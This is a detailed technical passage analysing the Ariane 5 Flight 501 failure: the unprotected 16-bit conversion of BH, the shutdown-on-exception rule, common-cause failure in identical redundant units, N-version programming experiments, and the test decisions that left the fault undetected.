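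### What the processor did with a number that did not fit

Lions and colleagues called the resulting exception an Operand Error, a name that puzzled Ada programmers. In a 1996 newsgroup discussion in which Garlington took part, Keith Thompson pointed out that Ada has no predefined exception with that name. An overflow would normally raise Constraint_Error or, with some older compilers, Numeric_Error. *How would Ariane 5 have behaved if overflow checking were not turned off?* (Hoefler, 2011) points out that Motorola uses the term in its processor manual. The Board was probably describing the error at the processor level, below the Ada program.

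O'Halloran's account fits this. He and a colleague went to the company that had written the software, printed out the code and read it. He analysed both the Ada source and the machine code, the instructions the processor carries out. He found that when the value was too large for 16 bits, the processor would set an operand error flag to record that the conversion had failed. He told Welcome to the Jungle that this "in itself did not cause the failure". Another part of the software later checked the flag, treated it as a sign of broken hardware and sent a diagnostic message. The message included the error's location in the program, which is how O'Halloran knew where to look.

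So the processor could have continued after the failed conversion. The unit stopped because its designers had programmed it to, so it is reasonable to ask what would have happened if the software had responded differently.

### A protected conversion beside an unprotected one

The Board did not publish any of the code, so the Ada below is a reconstruction with invented names. It shows only how the two kinds of conversion differ.

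```ada
type Int_16 is range -32_768 .. 32_767;

--  Protected: conversion of some other variable
Scaled := Other_Scale * Other;
if Scaled >= 32_767.0 then
   Other_Out := 32_767;
elsif Scaled <= -32_768.0 then
   Other_Out := -32_768;
else
   Other_Out := Int_16 (Scaled);
end if;

--  Unprotected: conversion of BH
BH_Out := Int_16 (BH_Scale * BH);
```

The protected version checks the scaled floating-point number against both limits and converts it only if it fits. The unprotected version is one line and gives the same result as long as the number stays in range. Lions and colleagues found evidence that four variables were protected in the real code but did not describe how. The programmers may have substituted another value or attached an exception handler.

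A guard is easy to get slightly wrong. Jézéquel and Meyer published a short one for BH while arguing for a different programming method, and Garlington found two faults in it. It took BH as an integer, so the overflow would have happened before the check, and it had no lower limit. He also warned that someone might take the upper limit from the system specification and forget to adjust it for the scale in the code, in which case the guard would let through the value it was supposed to stop.

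### The 80% load target

The first reason for leaving some conversions unprotected was that the project had set a maximum workload target of 80% for the inertial unit's processor. Lions and colleagues reported this as something they had been told, and did not give the actual load.

A load target of 80% is ordinary practice in software that has to keep up with a moving vehicle. The inertial unit had a base period of one millisecond. If it had to finish its work within each period, a load of 80% would leave 0.2 milliseconds spare for unusually slow cases and later additions. Each guard uses a little of that time. Suppose the processor could carry out 1,000 instructions per period and a guard took 10. Three more guards, running in every period, would add three percentage points to the load. A computer already at 79% would then exceed the target, while one at 70% would still be well below it.

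However, the partners had chosen the 80% figure, and the computer would not have failed at 81%. The project could probably have accepted a small excess if anyone had thought the three guards were important.

Berry objected that if the programmers left out protection to save processing time, they could have saved more by removing the useless alignment code altogether. This seems right for Ariane 5. The unit ran alignment alongside its flight calculations only during the 50-second window, so the load was probably highest then, and Ariane 5 did not need alignment during that window. The objection is weaker for Ariane 4, where alignment had to overlap with flight mode until lift-off in case of a late hold. Stopping alignment at lift-off would have shortened the period of high load without lowering the peak.

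The load target explains why the engineers did not protect every variable, but they had other reasons for choosing which ones to leave unprotected.

### Seven variables at risk, four protected

The search for dangerous conversions seems to have been thorough. According to Lions and colleagues, the analysis covered every operation that could raise an exception, in particular every conversion from floating point to integer, and identified seven variables at risk, including BH. The engineers had therefore considered overflow, contrary to some retellings, and their error was in what they concluded about BH after identifying it.

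Berry said that CNES had asked for a check that this code could not produce run-time errors such as overflows, and that the check covered everything except the line that failed. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's statement that the analysis covered BH and that further reasoning then cleared it, though Berry may have been describing the same events loosely. He linked the omission to one of the Board's recommendations, that reviewers should consider the substance of an argument and not just confirm that someone has done a verification.

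The accounts also differ on the guard itself. According to Welcome to the Jungle, the company originally included a guard against values too large for 16 bits, then removed it to reduce the load on the processor. The same source quotes O'Halloran as saying that the engineers "didn't understand the consequence of removing that seemingly innocuous condition". According to the Board's report, engineers protected four variables and decided not to protect three, but the report does not mention any guard being removed.

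If engineers did remove a guard, somebody had once taken an overflow of BH seriously enough to write code for it, and the load target was the direct reason the overflow went uncaught. In the Board's version, the load target limited how many variables the engineers could protect, and they chose which ones by reasoning about likely values. The Board's version is probably more reliable because it dates from within weeks of the investigation and O'Halloran was one of the nine members responsible for it, whereas the interview appeared 24 years later.

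### A conversion that may have had no purpose

The calculation that overflowed may have been unnecessary even on Ariane 4. *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005) summarises a paper by O'Halloran on the history of the inertial unit. The original Ariane 4 unit had mechanical gyroscopes, and its programmers wrote the quick realignment feature in assembler, a language close to machine code. When engineers switched to laser gyroscopes to reduce hardware failures, they also moved many functions into new software written in Ada. The process that later failed made little sense in the laser unit, and the Board's best guess was that it was left over from the mechanical one.

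This is a second-hand guess that does not appear in the Board's public report. If it is correct, the programmers would have been reproducing a calculation whose original purpose no longer existed, which might help explain why nobody fully understood which values BH could take.

The project seems to have reused an old requirement when it changed from mechanical to laser gyroscopes, and then reused the laser unit's software on Ariane 5. The Ariane 5 unit took its software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Ladkin concluded that Flight 501 involved a reused requirement but no reused software, since none of the old assembler seemed to remain in the Ada program. He seems to be right about the change of gyroscopes, but not about the move to Ariane 5.

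### "Physically limited" or "a large margin of safety"

The engineers left three variables unprotected because they judged that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. A physical limit holds on any vehicle. For example, the sine of an angle cannot exceed 1. But a margin of safety depends on how the vehicle moves, so a margin that is large on one vehicle can be too small on another.

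The Board called the engineers' reasoning faulty but did not say which of the two reasons they had given for BH. BH was in effect physically limited on the pad, where the rocket has no horizontal velocity, but not in flight, because a launcher must reach a horizontal velocity of several kilometres per second to enter orbit. On Ariane 4, BH stayed small because the alignment window closed while the rocket was still moving mostly upwards, so whether it stayed within range depended on both the shape of the trajectory and the length of the window.

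Lions and colleagues found that, when the project decided to leave BH unprotected, nobody had analysed or fully understood which values it might take if alignment continued after lift-off. The engineers may have been thinking of the rocket on the launch pad, and could easily have mistakenly applied to flight an argument that was valid for a stationary rocket.

*Ariane 501: A Costly Risk Myth* (Hamilton, 2005) offers a more favourable reading, arguing that the project deliberately chose to treat such an extreme value as a sign of a system fault and let the exception stop the unit. On the pad this would have been sensible, because a unit that calculates a large horizontal velocity for a stationary rocket is faulty and should not fly. This reasoning is consistent with the engineers' decision, but the Board's report does not attribute it to them. It would have failed on Ariane 5 for the same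 reason as the margin argument, because a large BH in flight was a normal result of the rocket's motion.

Hamilton added that the decision held up on all 113 Ariane 4 missions. That probably overstates the evidence, because 113 is the rocket's total number of successful launches, and Furniss had counted only 57 for this type of inertial unit before Flight 501.

### How large the margin was

Lions and colleagues confirmed that during the first 40 seconds of flight, BH could not reach the limit on Ariane 4, "with an adequate operational margin". They also found that horizontal velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5 because of its high initial acceleration and different trajectory. They published no curve of BH for either rocket, but a rough calculation shows how large the margin might have been.

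Suppose that BH grew in proportion to time and reached its limit, L, 30 seconds after lift-off on Ariane 5. Suppose also that it grew at a fifth of that rate on Ariane 4. Then, on Ariane 4 at 40 seconds:

BH = (1/5) × (40/30) × L ≈ 0.27 L

On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias (BH) would have reached about 27% of the limit when the alignment function was due to stop. The same assumptions give 133% on Ariane 5.

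BH probably grew faster than linearly, because a rocket leans over gradually and its sideways acceleration increases as it does. The table below shows the same calculation for steeper growth, still assuming that BH reached the limit on Ariane 5 at 30 seconds and was always a fifth as large on Ariane 4.

| Assumed growth of BH | Ariane 4 at 40 seconds | Ariane 5 at 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to time | 27% of the limit | 133% |
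| With the square of time | 36% | 178% |
| With the cube of time | 47% | 237% |

The result for Ariane 4 does not depend much on the shape of the curve. BH would reach the limit within 40 seconds only if it grew faster than the fifth power of time, so the engineers were right that the margin was large. Under the linear assumption, BH could have been almost four times as big on Ariane 4 without overflowing, but on Ariane 5 it was five times as big as on Ariane 4.

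The overflow on Ariane 5 was also fairly small. If BH grew in proportion to time or to the square of time, a scale with twice the range would have held every value until the alignment function stopped. In Garlington's example, that scale would allow values from −50 to 50, with half the precision. The conversion would have been easy to fix if anyone had known that it needed fixing.

### Who agreed to the decision, and where they recorded it

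A comparison like the one above needs the trajectories of both rockets. Lions and colleagues found no evidence that the engineers had used any trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. This wording covers Ariane 4 as well as Ariane 5, so the old rocket seems to have had a real margin that nobody had calculated. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the inertial unit's specification.

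The judgement was hard to reuse safely because the engineers described the margin only as "large". If they had recorded that BH reached, for example, 27% of its limit on the most demanding Ariane 4 trajectory, somebody on the Ariane 5 project could have multiplied that figure by five to estimate the value for the new rocket.

Partners at several contractual levels jointly decided to leave the conversion unprotected, but the knowledge needed to find the mistake was divided between them. The supplier knew the code and the scale, while the companies responsible for the whole launcher knew the trajectory. Garlington similarly argued that the fault was in how the inertial unit operated within the larger Ariane 5 system, which was another company's responsibility. The supplier might not have had the expertise to find it. Each partner may have taken the others' agreement as evidence that someone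 had checked, although the Board did not say so.

The source code protected four variables but not the other three, and Lions and colleagues found no reference in it to a justification for leaving those three unprotected. Because the project produced so much documentation, they wrote, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

A comment beside the conversion might have prompted a question, especially if it named Ariane 4 and the time when the window closed. Garlington doubted that comments or checks in the code would have been enough. In his experience, the senior system engineers who could judge a claim about the trajectory often preferred ordinary documents to source code. He also thought the Board's wording left it unclear whether the documents had stated the assumption explicitly. The Board recommended giving justification documents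 the same attention as code and keeping the two consistent. This seems sensible, since a clear statement in either place would have helped only if someone who knew the new trajectory had read it.

### If the software had saturated the value or ignored the error

Saturating a value means replacing it with the nearest value that fits, as the protected conversion in the reconstruction does. On Flight 501, a saturating conversion would have output 32,767 for BH from H0 plus 36.7 seconds until the alignment function stopped at H0 plus 47 seconds. That number would have been wrong, but BH was already meaningless as a measure of alignment because the rocket was moving.

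The flight would probably have continued normally, as Ariane 4 flights did with the same disrupted alignment. In an August 1996 newsgroup post, Garlington interpreted the Board's report to mean that the unit kept calculating alignment corrections after it entered flight mode but did not apply them. However, the overflow of BH stopped both computers, so the flight provided no evidence about whether either of the other two unprotected variables would have overflowed in the last ten seconds of the window.

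Ignoring the error would probably have worked too. On a processor that keeps only the lowest 16 bits, BH could have jumped from a large positive number to a large negative one, but this would not have mattered because nothing in flight depended on BH.

Ignoring an overflow is not always safe. If the same jump occurred in a velocity that the flight program was using, the rocket would appear to be moving in the opposite direction, and the on-board computer might steer hard to correct it. Saturation is safer because the error starts at zero and grows gradually as the true value moves past the limit. But a saturated number looks like a valid measurement, so the software should also record that it has reached the limit. The right response depends on what the number is for, and BH had no use after lift-off on Flight 501.

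The engineers had another option that would have avoided most of the conflict with the load target. They could have put one exception handler around the whole alignment function:

```ada
begin
   Update_Alignment;
exception
   when others =>
      Alignment_Valid := False;
end;
```

This is also a reconstruction, and it assumes that the operand error reached the program as an Ada exception. Any overflow inside the alignment function would have ended that function's calculation and marked its results as invalid, while the rest of the unit kept working. On the pad, the launch team could have used the invalid mark to stop the countdown. The handler would have run only after an exception, so it would have added very little to the processor's normal load, and it would have covered every conversion in the function without anyone having to judge which were safe. The Board similarly recommended that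 the project consider confining exceptions to the tasks in which they occur. But the system specification for the inertial unit required it to shut down its processor after any exception, so this handler would have departed from the specification.

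## Why both inertial units shut down for the same reason

Each inertial unit had to shut down after any exception, a rule that relied on a second unit to take over. On Flight 501, the second unit was running the same program on the same rocket and had already stopped, so the on-board computer could not switch to it.

### Random failures and design faults

A random failure is the breakdown of one piece of hardware, such as a solder joint that cracks or a memory chip that wears out. It comes at an unpredictable time and is largely independent of the state of other units. A design fault is a mistake in the specification or design. Every copy contains it, and the same conditions trigger it in all of them.

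Software has only design faults, because a program does not wear out. Lions and colleagues pointed out that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". The abstract of *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study, makes the same distinction. Hardware units wear out independently, so duplicating them can improve reliability greatly, but duplicating software may not.

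A backup can still help against a design fault if the two units operate under different conditions, but on Ariane 5 both units measured the same motion and ran the alignment function for the same 50 seconds. Each had its own sensors, so their BH values probably differed slightly, which may be why the units did not stop at exactly the same moment. Both values were still bound to pass the limit as the rocket gained horizontal speed.

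A common-cause failure is the loss of several redundant units for one shared reason, such as a design fault, a shared power supply, or a heat source that reaches all of them.

### How shared failures change the odds

Suppose each inertial unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight. This number is only an illustration, since the Board published no failure rate. If the two units fail independently, the chance of losing both is:

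0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

This is 1 in a million, so adding the backup makes the loss of all inertial data a thousand times less likely.

Now suppose that 5% of each unit's failures come from a cause that also disables the other unit. Reliability engineers often write this fraction as β (beta) and the chance that one unit fails as p. The rocket can lose both units through a shared failure or through two separate ones:

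P(both) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

= 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)²

≈ 0.000050 + 0.000001

The total is about 50 in a million, 50 times the figure for independent units. Nearly all of it comes from shared failures, so the value of the backup depends mainly on how small β is.

If both units contain a design fault that the flight is certain to trigger, the rocket loses both every time, however good their hardware is. The table below gives the number of flights in a million on which the rocket would lose all its inertial units, assuming that a shared failure disables every unit on board.

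| Units carried | Independent failures | 5% of failures shared | Design fault certain to be triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two identical | 1 | 51 | 1,000,000 |
| Three identical | 0.001 | 50 | 1,000,000 |

A design fault shared by both units can cause more failures than all other faults combined, even if few flights trigger it. If 1 flight in 100 met the triggering conditions, an identical pair would fail on about 10,000 flights in a million, ten times as often as a single unit with sound software. The chance of meeting those conditions depends on the rocket as well as the unit, as the BH overflow showed.

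### The shutdown rule

The system specification required an inertial unit to respond to any kind of exception by indicating the failure on the databus, storing the details in its permanent memory and shutting down its processor.

Each step is reasonable if the cause is broken hardware. The message signals the on-board computer to switch to the backup, and the stored details help engineers find the broken part. The shutdown prevents a faulty computer from sending wrong but believable angles. Stopping a suspect unit does little harm if an identical working unit is running in parallel.

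Lions and colleagues traced the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures, and noted that the supplier had only followed the specification. They also found that the project had considered software correct until shown to be at fault, and they had reason to believe that this view prevailed in other Ariane 5 software. On that view, an exception is evidence of broken hardware, which fits O'Halloran's account of how the code treated the error flag. The Board favoured the opposite assumption, that software is faulty until the best accepted methods show it to be correct.

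The shutdown rule seems to have applied regardless of circumstances. An exception in the alignment function, which the rocket no longer needed, shut down a unit just as an exception in the attitude calculation would have. Nothing in the Board's description suggests that the response depended on whether the rocket had left the pad or whether the other unit was still working. A false alarm on the pad would delay the launch, but in flight it would leave the rocket without a backup, and a second one in the remaining unit would end the mission.

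Lions and colleagues judged it infeasible to restart a unit after a shutdown because its orientation is too difficult to recalculate. The unit tracks its orientation only by adding up every turn since the alignment on the pad, and a new alignment would have required a stationary rocket.

A different design might have saved the latest attitude every few milliseconds and resumed from there after a restart. If the interruption lasted a tenth of a second and the rocket was turning at one degree per second, the error would be only about a tenth of a degree. Restarting could clear a momentary hardware upset, but it would not fix a design fault. If the restarted program ran the alignment function again, BH would still be too large and the unit would stop again.

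In the Board's report, Lions and colleagues wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". Their sharpest criticism was that the rule had switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment". This seems fair, because both units' sensors were working and the rocket was steering normally on the active unit's data until that unit's processor stopped.

### How diagnostic data passed as flight data

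The on-board computer was programmed to receive angles and velocities from the active inertial unit in every data cycle. A databus carries only bits, and the receiving program usually interprets them by their position in the message. For example, it might treat the third 16-bit word as the rocket's pitch angle. If other data arrives in that position, the program will still convert it to an angle.

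If the format counted angles in steps of 180/32,768 of a degree, so that the 16-bit range covered a full turn, a diagnostic word containing 16,384, perhaps as part of a memory address, would be read as a pitch of exactly 90 degrees. The flight program would try to correct the angle by swinging the nozzles as far as they could go. The Board did not publish the real format or the pattern the unit sent.

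Two simple checks can catch this kind of confusion. The sender can flag each message as flight data or diagnostic data, and the receiver can test whether the values are physically possible. For example, a change of 90 degrees within one 72-millisecond cycle would require the rocket to turn at 1,250 degrees per second, which no launcher can do.

The on-board computer may well have detected that the active unit had failed, since the unit had to report this on the databus. If so, the problem was how the flight program handled the failure of both units. It apparently had no instruction to ignore the active unit, so it kept using that unit's messages.

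Le Lann argued that the on-board computer should have had separate tasks for flying the rocket and handling error messages, each with a list of the messages it could receive. This would have kept diagnostic messages out of the steering calculation. He accepted that it would not have saved Flight 501, and he was probably right. Without attitude data, the computer could have held the nozzles still or guessed the attitude from the last good values, but most of the climb to orbit remained. The separation could still help on a flight where only one unit failed, because the computer might otherwise act on a cycle of diagnostic data before switching to the backup.

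### Le Lann's argument about redundancy

Le Lann, a computer scientist at INRIA, thought the deeper mistake was that nobody had specified how the inertial units might fail. He inferred from the Board's report that the design tacitly assumed that a failed unit would stop sending data, which he called "crash-only" behaviour, and that at most one unit would fail. Flight 501 violated both assumptions, since the active unit went on sending data after it failed and the backup had failed too.

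The number of units a system needs depends on these assumptions. Call the number of units n and the largest number that may fail f. If failed units always fall silent, the receiver needs only one survivor:

n > f

With one possible failure, two units are enough. But if a failed unit can send wrong values, the correct units have to outnumber the wrong ones. There are n − f correct units, so the condition is:

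n − f > f, or n > 2f

Majority voting requires three units to tolerate one failure and five to tolerate two. If one unit of a pair reports a tilt of 2 degrees and the other reports 30, the receiver cannot determine from these values alone which is right. If at most one unit can fail, a third unit that also reports about 2 degrees would show that the 30-degree reading is wrong.

Ariane 5's two inertial units were enough to tolerate one unit failing silently, but not one sending wrong values, because the on-board computer could not outvote a bad unit. Each unit therefore had to detect its own faults and shut down, which helps explain why the shutdown rule was so severe. The rule was meant to ensure that a faulty unit went silent, but the units then sent diagnostic data that the flight program did not recognise.

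Le Lann's other point matters more for Flight 501. He argued that assuming at most f of n units will fail makes sense only if no single fault can make all of them fail in the same way. Engineers can justify that assumption by proving that the requirements, design and dimensioning are correct, in which case identical copies are acceptable. Otherwise they need units with different designs, known as diversified redundancy. The Ariane project had done neither, and he compared its reliance on identical copies to "building on quicksand".

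In a later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann listed questions that somebody should have asked, including what failure model the designers assumed for the processors and whether a common-mode failure of the inertial units was possible. He thought software engineers were unlikely to raise these questions, because answering them is the job of the people who design the whole on-board system.

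Le Lann recognised that the software could have been proved to meet its specification and the rocket would still have been lost, because the specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory. He therefore wanted proofs to begin with the requirements, which would have helped provided that the requirements included the trajectory.

### A third identical unit, and a vote

A third identical unit would have stopped within a fraction of a second of the other two. Le Lann called the Ariane arrangement the weakest type of redundancy imaginable and contrasted it with the US Space Shuttle's four redundant computers. But he wrote that extra copies do not help when they share a system engineering fault, and that more than two units would not have saved Flight 501.

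In majority voting, the receiver compares the values from at least three units and uses the one most of them agree on. This works well when one unit goes wrong. If a single Ariane unit had sent diagnostic data while two others sent correct angles, a vote would have rejected the diagnostic data.

On Flight 501, a third identical unit would also have been sending diagnostic data, and a vote among the three might even have accepted that data as correct. According to O'Halloran, the diagnostic message included the error's location in the program, which would have been the same in every unit. If the rest of the message also matched, all three outputs would have been identical.

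Le Lann suggested that checks and voting in the on-board computers could have compensated for the missing check on BH. This depends on his belief that the inertial unit sent BH to the on-board computer, which used it to steer. Lions and colleagues described BH as an internal result of the alignment function and blamed the loss on the inertial unit's shutdown after BH overflowed. A check in the on-board computers would have come too late to prevent that shutdown.

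### Separately written software

The remaining way to use a vote is to make the units different. In N-version programming, several teams write their own programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all at once and uses the majority result. The method relies on different teams making different mistakes, so that their programs rarely fail on the same input.

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested this in an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at the two universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other,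 though they could consult any reference book.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experimenters accepted it. Every program got a different set, so that the screening would not remove mistakes that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 results, and a run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong.

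Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of the inputs. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, a difference of about 100 standard deviations, which chance can't explain. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

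Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one program tested whether three points were in a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, when an angle of 180 degrees also counts. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a common teacher or classroom probably didn't cause them.

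Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students criticised Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment for casual programming, inadequate testing and too small a problem. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also cited a NASA-led study in which David Eckhardt's group tested 20 programs from four universities, written using a method close to the one Avizienis recommended, and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI-written programs and again found far more shared failures than independence predicts.

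The criticism about size has some force, since the 1986 programs were at most about 1,000 lines long and mostly written by students with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. But the group's most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others, which suggests that experience alone does not remove the problem.

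Using separately written versions still improved reliability in the experiment. In the figures from Knight and Leveson's reply, a single program failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, and voting groups of three failed on about 40. Based on the counts in the 1986 paper, groups of three would have failed on only about 1 input in a million if the programs had failed independently. Voting therefore made the system roughly 17 times more reliable, compared with the several hundred times expected from independent failures.

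Whether 17 times is enough depends on the reliability required. For critical systems in commercial aircraft, US regulators' standard is in practice no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at such levels. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can run two programs long enough to learn how often they fail together. Ariane 5's design goal of 98.5% reliability was far less demanding, so a modest gain might have been worthwhile if the project could afford a second program.

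### Different teams with the same specification

Knight and Leveson's students had a specification that earlier experimenters had used and corrected, and Knight and Leveson did not think it had caused the shared mistakes. The specification of the Ariane inertial unit, by contrast, omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory. A second team working from it would have received the same rule for exceptions, presumably the same requirement to continue alignment for 50 seconds, and no figure for how fast the new rocket gained horizontal speed.

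A second team might still have avoided the overflow by giving BH a wider range, protecting every conversion or designing an alignment function that did not calculate BH. The last is quite plausible if the calculation was a leftover from the older mechanical unit, as the Board suspected. Any of these choices would have kept the second unit running. One working unit would have been enough, because the on-board computer would have switched to it when the other unit reported its failure, without needing a vote.

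So different software had a real chance of saving Flight 501, and I would not put that chance near zero or near certainty.

The outcome would have depended on luck, because the second team could not have learned from the specification that its range was too small. If the team had wanted real figures for horizontal velocity, it would probably have used data from Ariane 4 flights, the only flights available. It could also have introduced an overflow elsewhere, and the shutdown rule would have stopped its unit too.

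The Shape of Code notes that people often suspect a shared specification of causing common mistakes, but its author knows of no published study of this. Knight and Leveson described two attempts to vary the specification as well as the program. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in three languages, but the same person wrote all of them. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two independent specifications written in a formal language and checked them against each other mathematically before programming began.

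A comparison of that kind would have exposed the Ariane problem only if one of the writers had included the new trajectory. But a project willing to include the trajectory could have put it in its single existing specification at much lower cost, as the Board later recommended.

### Continuing to send the best available data

The Board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending "best effort data". Lions and colleagues wrote that the computers in the inertial units could have continued to provide their best estimates of the attitude. On Flight 501 those estimates would probably have been as good as before the exception, because the alignment function caused it and the attitude calculation was sound. With them, the rocket would have survived despite the overflow.

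Shutting down is a good response when it leaves a system in a safe state. Knight and Leveson gave two examples from the 1980s. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and if they disagreed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew could still land safely. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results. A launcher has a safe state on the pad, where controllers can stop the countdown, but none after lift-off.

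The drawback of best-effort data is that a unit with broken hardware will also keep sending data. With only two units, the on-board computer cannot identify the faulty one by comparing them, as Le Lann's condition shows. The units would therefore need to mark their data as suspect after an exception. The on-board computer could then use unmarked data whenever either unit supplied them, and marked data only if both units had reported an error.

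This arrangement would handle most random failures as the original rule did, by switching to the healthy unit. It would differ when both units reported errors. The original rule made the loss of the rocket certain in that case, so using suspect data could hardly be worse. The on-board computer would still need to check that the values were physically possible, in case one of the units really was broken.

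Lions and colleagues also asked the project to reconsider which components it classed as critical, taking software failures into account, particularly single-point failures (faults that can disable a whole system on their own). By that measure, two inertial units running the same program are a single point of failure, even though they are separate boxes. The Board similarly asked the project team to propose solutions to potential software problems in the rocket's two on-board computers, especially in switching from one to the other, and to have outside experts review those solutions.

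## What it meant for the inertial unit to be validated

The project treated the inertial unit as validated before Flight 501 because it had passed its qualification tests and flown on dozens of successful Ariane 4 launches. But no test of the unit had simulated an Ariane 5 climb, and every earlier launch had followed an Ariane 4 trajectory.

### Meeting a specification and suiting a use

An inertial unit's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which engineers have shown that it works. It covers temperature, vibration, the rocket's turn rate, and the rocket's horizontal speed while the alignment function is running. A unit can be well inside its envelope on most of these conditions and outside it on one, in which case it may still work, but engineers have not shown that it will.

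Verification means checking that software behaves as specified under all the conditions its specification covers. Validation means checking that the specification covers every condition the system will meet in service, and that the specified behaviour is what the users need.

On Flight 501 the inertial units did most of what their specification required, including keeping the alignment function running after lift-off and shutting down when an exception occurred. A tester checking them against the specification would have found little wrong. The unprotected conversion was a design error, but the specification apparently contained no figure for horizontal speed that would have exposed it.

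### The missing trajectory

Lions and colleagues did not explain in their public report why the partners agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The partners may have wanted to keep the unit common across launchers, since a specification written around that trajectory would have described a product specific to Ariane 5.

The trajectory data would have been a table of the accelerations and turn rates expected at each moment of the flight, with allowances for wind and engine performance. An engineer at the supplier could have added up the horizontal accelerations to get a speed, calculated the horizontal bias (BH) from it, and checked whether BH would fit in the 16-bit integer. Without the table, the supplier could not make that check and had little contractual reason to try.

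The omission affected testing too, because engineers normally derive tests from requirements. The Board considered the omission the main reason nobody tested the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight.

Eachus (1997), in *Re: Papers on the Ariane-5 crash and Design by Contract*, a newsgroup post from the Mitre Corporation, saw no evidence that the Ariane 5 flight requirements had ever been in the same building as the Ariane 4 guidance specifications. He thought that even a cursory review of the specification would have caught the problem, but he gave no sources. The project did have the trajectory, because engineers simulated complete Ariane 5 flights at the Aerospatiale site. A cursory review might also have missed the problem, because the unit's specification contained neither the trajectory nor the unit's own limits, and a reviewer would have had to get both from elsewhere and compare them.

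### Four levels of qualification

The flight control system went through four levels of qualification. Each level was meant to check what the previous one could not, so that together they would cover every subsystem and then the complete system. The table shows how this worked out for the inertial unit. The stage integration row is partly inference because the Board gave no details of that level.

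| Level | What engineers checked | What they left untested in the inertial unit |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment qualification | Each device on its own, under severe environmental conditions | The Ariane 5 countdown, flight sequence and trajectory |
| Software qualification | The on-board computer's software | The unit's own software |
| Stage integration | Probably the equipment as fitted together in each stage | Behaviour in flight, since the hardware stood still |
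| System validation | The flight control system in simulated flights | The real unit, which software models replaced |

Lions and colleagues described the equipment tests as rigorous for all environmental factors and more severe than Ariane 5 was expected to need. But the tests did not include the sequence of events from countdown to flight. The supplier could have tested this by mounting the unit on a turntable to reproduce the rocket's rotation while feeding in artificial accelerometer signals. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure.

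The other main opportunity to detect the fault was the system validation at the Functional Simulation Facility on Aerospatiale's site. Engineers there ran many complete simulated flights. Some followed the planned trajectory, while others varied the rocket's characteristics or the atmospheric conditions, or included equipment failures to test whether the system recovered. The simulations used many of the real devices, but specially written software modules replaced the two inertial units.

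A module of this kind takes the simulated rocket's motion and outputs the angles and velocities that a working unit would report. It does not need to find north on the pad, so the modules presumably had no alignment function and no BH to overflow. Engineers could use them to test the switch from the active unit to the backup, but only for the kinds of failure they had thought to program.

Engineers connected the real inertial unit to the on-board computer in some open-loop tests, in which the computer's output did not affect the unit's next input. As the Board understood it, these tests checked only the electrical connections and the exchange of messages on the databus.

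Lions and colleagues accepted that a simulator sometimes has to replace real equipment, provided someone first checks carefully that earlier levels of testing have covered that equipment completely. The Ariane 5 project justified leaving the inertial units out of the system tests by pointing to the equipment tests, but the supplier had based those on a specification that left out the rocket's trajectory.

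### Two ways to put a real unit in the loop

In a closed-loop test, a system's outputs affect the simulated flight that produces its next inputs. For Ariane 5, a computer would simulate the rocket's motion, send it to the inertial unit as sensor signals, and calculate how the rocket would respond to the resulting nozzle commands.

No test bench can reproduce a launcher's large accelerations in all three directions, so the accelerometers cannot simply measure a simulated flight. Lions and colleagues described two ways around this.

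Method A puts the unit on a table that rotates around three axes, so the laser gyroscopes measure real rotation, while artificial signals fed in through a test connector replace the accelerometer readings. In method B the unit stays still, and artificial signals replace both the accelerometer and gyroscope readings. Method A is likely to be accurate, within the limits of how quickly the table can move, but the Board called it "quite expensive". Method B is cheaper, and its accuracy depends mainly on the simulation behind it. Both methods test the unit's complete software and much of its electronics.

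Either method would probably have triggered the overflow, because the unit calculates horizontal velocity from its accelerometer readings and both methods supply those. Playing the planned trajectory into a single unit would have been enough to find the fault, without a closed loop, because the rocket was steering normally until the units stopped. A closed-loop test would also have shown the nozzles swinging to their limit in response to diagnostic data.

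### The 1992 decision

When the project first planned its tests, it recognised the importance of having real inertial units in the loop and chose method B. In 1992 it reversed this and decided to use only simulated units, for four reasons:

- The units should count as fully qualified by the equipment tests.
- The navigation software in the on-board computer needs very precise measurements, and the electronics that generated the test signals could not match that precision.
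- Engineers can make a model fail in whatever way they want to study, but not a real unit.
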